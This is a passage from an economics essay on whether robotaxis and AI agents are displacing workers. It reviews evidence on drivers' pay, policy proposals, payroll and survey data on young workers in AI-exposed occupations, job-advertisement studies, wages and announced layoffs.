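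New jobs looking after the cars will replace only a small part of the driving work. Former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars (Landymore, 2026, *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*). If a driver working 40 hours a week gives two rides an hour, Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides equal the work of 5,000 full-time drivers. If each of its 3,000 cars needed an hour of cleaning, charging and repairs a day, the work would employ about 525 people, or one for every ten drivers. Remote assistance might add a few dozen more, judging by how rarely the cars need help in California. Some of Waymo's rides are trips that nobody would otherwise have taken, so it has replaced fewer than 5,000 drivers.

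Truck drivers have hardly begun to face the same competition. Aurora's trucks started running without drivers only in 2025, and its fleet is tiny compared with the 2.2 million truck drivers, so any effect on their pay is still too small to measure.

### Proposals to protect drivers

According to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*, the union for Atlanta's ride-hailing drivers wants a fee of 50 cents to $1 on each robotaxi ride to pay for training and grants, a ban on robotaxi pick-ups at the airport, and caps on the number of robotaxis. The union has no combined data on members' pay, and says that petrol and insurance costs may also have reduced their earnings. Georgia's law broadly permits autonomous vehicles, so the city cannot grant all of these requests by itself.

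A $1 fee on a $17 fare is a tax of about 6 per cent, similar to the rates in the models of temporary automation taxes. If every American city had charged it in early 2026, Waymo would have paid about $21 million a year. The company has offered to set up a $20 million support fund for displaced drivers.

Uber supports a plan to help displaced workers and favours a managed mixture of human drivers and robotaxis. Khosrowshahi says that drivers in Atlanta and Austin are earning more. Gil (2026) reports in *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* that Uber plans to deploy at least 20,000 cars over six years, made by Lucid and using self-driving technology from the start-up Nuro. The three companies began testing without safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026. In a working paper, Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin warn that a badly managed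 transition could lower drivers' incomes and give customers worse service. This could happen, for example, if a platform assigns rides to its own cars first and human drivers quit before it has enough cars for a busy Friday night.

Shanghai requires robotaxi companies to run their services jointly with traditional taxi operators, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025). California's legislature twice passed bills that would have required a person on board heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

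A minimum wage for drivers might not raise their total earnings much. When Seattle set minimum pay for app-based delivery work in 2024, base pay per task doubled, but tips and the number of tasks fell, and monthly earnings did not rise overall, according to NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers*. Higher pay for human drivers would also make robotaxis more attractive to the platforms.

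Caps on robotaxis, or a guaranteed minimum share of rides for human drivers, would directly control the speed of the change. The closest test is New York, which required Uber's drivers to pass the same kind of courses and exams as taxi drivers. Abraham and colleagues found that established drivers there earned slightly more after Uber arrived, though this is evidence from only one city. Limiting robotaxis would also deny passengers cheaper rides and, judging by Waymo's safety record, leave more people injured on the roads.

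## Is AI displacing workers faster than they can move?

Robotaxis compete with drivers in only a few cities, but language models reached offices everywhere at about the same time. If language models were displacing workers faster than they could find other jobs, the unemployment rate should be rising. In November 2026 the American rate fell to 4.0 per cent, which is low by historical standards.

Many of that month's other figures were weak. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and that the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) had shrunk by a million in a year. Someone who stops looking for work no longer counts as unemployed. If that million had all kept looking without success, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6 per cent. That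 is an upper limit, and most of the fall in the labour force probably has causes other than people giving up looking for work, such as retirement and low immigration. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), says that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

Unemployment has not risen most among the workers most exposed to AI, at least in the early years. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Washington think tank EIG, divided workers into five groups by exposure. Between 2022 and the beginning of 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by more in the least exposed group. But this comparison sorts people by occupation, so it can't place graduates who have never had a job. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment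 among recent graduates at 5.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, when the overall rate was a little over 4 per cent.

### Has the mix of jobs changed unusually fast?

If AI were emptying whole occupations, the mix of jobs in the economy would change quickly. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, measures this with a dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of |share of workers now − share at the start|

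Suppose half of all workers are in offices, 30 per cent in shops and 20 per cent in care, and a few years later the shares are 47, 30 and 23 per cent. The shares have changed by 3, 0 and 3 points, and D is half the sum, or 3 per cent. This is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the Yale researchers compare the change in the mix of jobs over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the change in similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix changed only slightly faster than in the earlier periods, and the faster change began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly moved.

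These results end in the summer of 2025, before most companies had agents that could carry out long tasks. The index also responds to other changes in the economy, so it can only detect a large effect from AI. The researchers compare the method to a smoke alarm that would detect a house fire but might miss a small fire on the stove.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence of small-scale displacement comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from firms that were in ADP's data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. The paper ranks occupations by exposure score and divides them into fifths.

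Across all ages, they find no widespread displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, a difference of roughly half a percentage point a year.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a 19 per cent shortfall, because employment in the exposed occupations, at 89 per cent of its old level, is 19 per cent lower than the 110 per cent it would have reached if it had kept pace with the rest. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 per cent.

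This group is small enough for the Yale index to miss. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. A 19 per cent shortfall among those exposed workers is therefore at most 1.1 per cent of all jobs, and would move D by about one point over three and a half years.

The shortfall arose because firms hired fewer young people. Workers in nearly every group left or lost their jobs less often than before, and among the young this decline was at least as large in exposed occupations as in others. California may be an exception. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues at the California Policy Lab examined claims for unemployment benefit there and found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

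Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do. Some requests hand over a whole task, and others ask for help with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. A one-standard-deviation increase in that kind of use was associated with a fall in employment of about 10 per cent at ages 22 to 25, about 4 per cent at 26 to 30, and almost nothing above 40. Occupations where people mostly ask for help showed no such decline, and workers in their forties gained slightly.

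### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they don't estimate AI's effect. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and several other changes affected office work at about the same time. The researchers tested some of these other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows how much worse young workers' employment did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, using firms with records back to 2018.

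| What the comparison allows for | Gap at ages 22–25, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Allowing for interest rates makes almost no difference to the results, even though the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022 and firms hire less when borrowing is expensive. However, the researchers measured sensitivity to interest rates using changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods. Their test may be a poor guide to how the 2022 increases affected consultancies or software firms.

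Education matters much more. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, and in the sample that starts in 2021 the estimate falls to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at exactly what people learn from textbooks, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. With all three factors included, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 3, so the result is consistent with a very large effect and with none.

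Exposed jobs did unusually well for young people early in the pandemic, and their advantage over other jobs grew by about 13 percentage points up to the middle of 2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. By November 2022 exposed jobs were back roughly where they had been in 2018 and 2019, so the first 13 points of the fall can be read as the end of a boom. The other 17 points came over the next three years, after the boom had ended, so its end can't explain them.

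The timing of the fall in hiring is another reason to doubt that AI caused it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites a Census Bureau study by Tucker, which found that hiring of young workers fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT appeared, though some of the trend may have begun earlier. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports similar findings for Britain, also beginning in 2022. Yet in September 2023 fewer than 4 per cent of American businesses said they used AI.

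The gap also did not widen faster once AI agents spread. It grew to 15 per cent in the 32 months to July 2025, or nearly half a point a month, and by another 4 points in the next 11 months, which is slightly slower. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the gap to have widened faster. However, employers may be slow to react, or may have stopped hiring in anticipation of what AI would do.

Employment among the most exposed young workers fell most, by about 19 per cent, in the states where people use Claude most, and least in the states where they use it least, which suggests that AI is a cause. The decline persists when the researchers leave out technology firms and programmers, and it also appears among tellers and office clerks, whose work can't easily be done from home. AI probably explains part of the gap, but these data are consistent with anything from a small part to most of it.

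### Payrolls and surveys disagree

Large firms and manufacturers are overrepresented among ADP's customers, and a sample limited to firms that survived throughout the study period leaves out start-ups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey. The survey's confidence interval extends to 5.5 points, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect by chance, but not one as large as in the payroll data.

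The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap is more than 20 points in both. They disagree on education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did 7 points worse than others in the ADP sample and 25 points better in the survey. Part of this difference comes from the survey's weights, the number of people each respondent represents, which shifted when the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration. Without the weights, the national gap in the survey doubles to about 5 points. Some young people may also have found work with employers that don't use ADP, such as small clinics. The payroll figures are probably a good guide to offices at large companies but exaggerate the gap for the country as a whole.

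The results for older workers are less certain than the phrase "no comparable gap" may suggest. For people aged 35 to 40, the estimated difference between the most and least exposed jobs is close to zero, but the margin of error is about 6 points either way. Employment among the most exposed workers in this group could have fallen by more than 1 per cent a year relative to the least exposed without the study detecting it.

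### What happens at companies that use AI

Exposure scores describe occupations, so they can't distinguish employers who use AI from those who don't. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, study companies instead, using 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They treat a company as having adopted generative AI when its advertisements mention using it. A company might adopt AI because its business is already changing, so they compare the foreign branches of adopting multinationals with similar branches of companies that have not adopted it.

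The junior share of staff falls at adopters' branches, mostly because the number of senior staff rises. If a branch with 40 juniors and 60 seniors hires 10 more seniors, the junior share drops from 40 to about 36 per cent, though no junior has lost a job. Reporting only the junior share can therefore make growth look like displacement. Total employment at the branches seems to have risen modestly. The estimates suggest that junior employment has shifted away from exposed occupations, as in the ADP data.

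The best-known study to find no effect is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time, but their earnings and hours did not change. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent, which few studies in this field can do. However, the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they cover chatbots that answer questions, not the later agents that can carry out the work.

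*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish AI agents from other uses of AI. Its data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2 per cent of the world's paid AI use. The paper counts a model as acting as an agent when its response ends with a request to use another program, for example to run code or search a database. Such responses made up 8.5 per cent of the text that passed through OpenRouter in September 2025 and 76.8 per cent a year later.

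The researchers don't know which companies use agents, so they infer it from share prices. For each of 1,784 listed American companies they fit

company's return = α + β × growth in agent use + b × market's return

to 26 weeks of data. A high β means that the shares tend to beat the market in weeks when agent use jumps. The researchers then counted the companies' job advertisements, 34.8 million in all. A β one standard deviation higher went with 2.1 per cent lower growth in advertisements over the next six months, and 3.2 per cent over nine.

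The researchers also looked at what happened after 29 September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable agent for programming. Before the release, companies with a high β advertised much as others did. Over the next six months, each additional standard deviation of β was associated with 4.7 per cent lower growth in job advertisements. The average company in the sample advertised about 334 jobs a month, so this is roughly 16 fewer a month. The decline was in non-senior jobs, and the estimate for senior jobs was not statistically significant.

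A β from 26 weekly figures is a noisy measure, and shares can rise with agent use because investors expect the company to sell more or to need fewer people, or because they are buying everything connected with AI. Borri and colleagues found that companies with a high β were more likely to mention AI agents in later official filings, which suggests that the measure captures something real. But the study compares companies with one another in the same month, so it would have found no effect if agents had led every company to advertise 10 per cent fewer jobs. Job advertisements also don't measure hiring directly, and AI has made them easier to write.

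### Pay

When demand for a kind of work falls, pay can fall instead of employment. American hourly pay rose by 3.0 per cent in the year to November 2026, while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so average hourly pay fell in real terms. This affects workers whether or not their work is exposed to AI, and probably has more to do with inflation than with AI.

Researchers who compare exposed jobs with others disagree about pay. In the ADP records, workers of all ages who stayed with the same firm got slightly smaller pay rises in exposed jobs, and starting pay for young workers showed no clear relation to exposure. Borri and colleagues found no fall in advertised wages. By contrast, Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth in those that use AI most fell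 by 6.7 per cent after 2023, with no detectable change in employment.

Their estimate probably reflects something other than AI. The fall is 24.3 per cent for service workers and not significant for top earners, although AI is most useful in highly paid office work. Low-paid workers got unusually large pay rises in 2021 and 2022, when employers were short of staff, and the end of that boom would produce the same pattern. The ADP figures cover only basic salaries, so they would not show cuts to bonuses or share awards, which matter most in highly paid jobs exposed to AI.

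### What employers say about layoffs

News reports often rely on the reasons companies give for job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the cuts that American employers announce. In 2025 employers announced about 1.2 million cuts and named AI as the reason for about 55,000, or less than 5 per cent.

That figure could be too high or too low. A chief executive who over-hired during the pandemic would rather tell investors that AI has made the company efficient, and a company that sells AI has even more reason to say so. Others may prefer to call the same cuts a restructuring, because blaming AI upsets the staff who remain. Many announced cuts never happen, or are made by not replacing people who leave. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) attributed weak hiring that autumn mainly to the economy and government policy.

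Company announcements would be a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs even if every employer were honest, because the clearest change in the payroll data is in hiring, and companies do not announce that they chose not to hire graduates. Surveys of firms have the same weakness, including the one in which 2 per cent of AI-using firms reported job cuts.

### Are young people moving?

In the ADP figures, the fall in exposed jobs reduced total employment at ages 22 to 25 by about 6 per cent, and growth in less exposed jobs added back about 4, leaving the total 1.9 per cent lower. So the less exposed jobs made up for about two-thirds of the loss in this age group. Some people who would once have become junior programmers or customer service agents presumably took those jobs, so the 19 per cent gap counts them twice, once as missing from exposed jobs and once as extra in less exposed ones. If each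 group started with 100 jobs and 10 people moved from exposed to less exposed ones, the groups would have 90 and 110 jobs, a gap of 18 per cent, with nobody out of work.

Young people have still fallen behind older workers, whose numbers at these firms grew in every age group, by up to 11 per cent. Moving can also lower young people's earnings. According to *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, employment among graduates with the most exposed degrees was 5 percentage points lower at first, and earnings were 13 per cent lower, partly because they went into lower-paying industries. For a graduate who would have earned $50,000, that is $6,500 a year. The study covers only their first years, so it is too early to say whether they catch up.

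Employment of young people in exposed jobs has so far fallen by about 3 per cent a year, slowly enough for employers to manage without dismissals. About a quarter of any group aged 22 to 25 turns 26 each year, so employers can shrink the group at that rate by hiring roughly an eighth fewer newcomers. Among all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations has kept growing. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reported that employment in exposed occupations contracted in June 2026, but one month is too little to show a change in trend.
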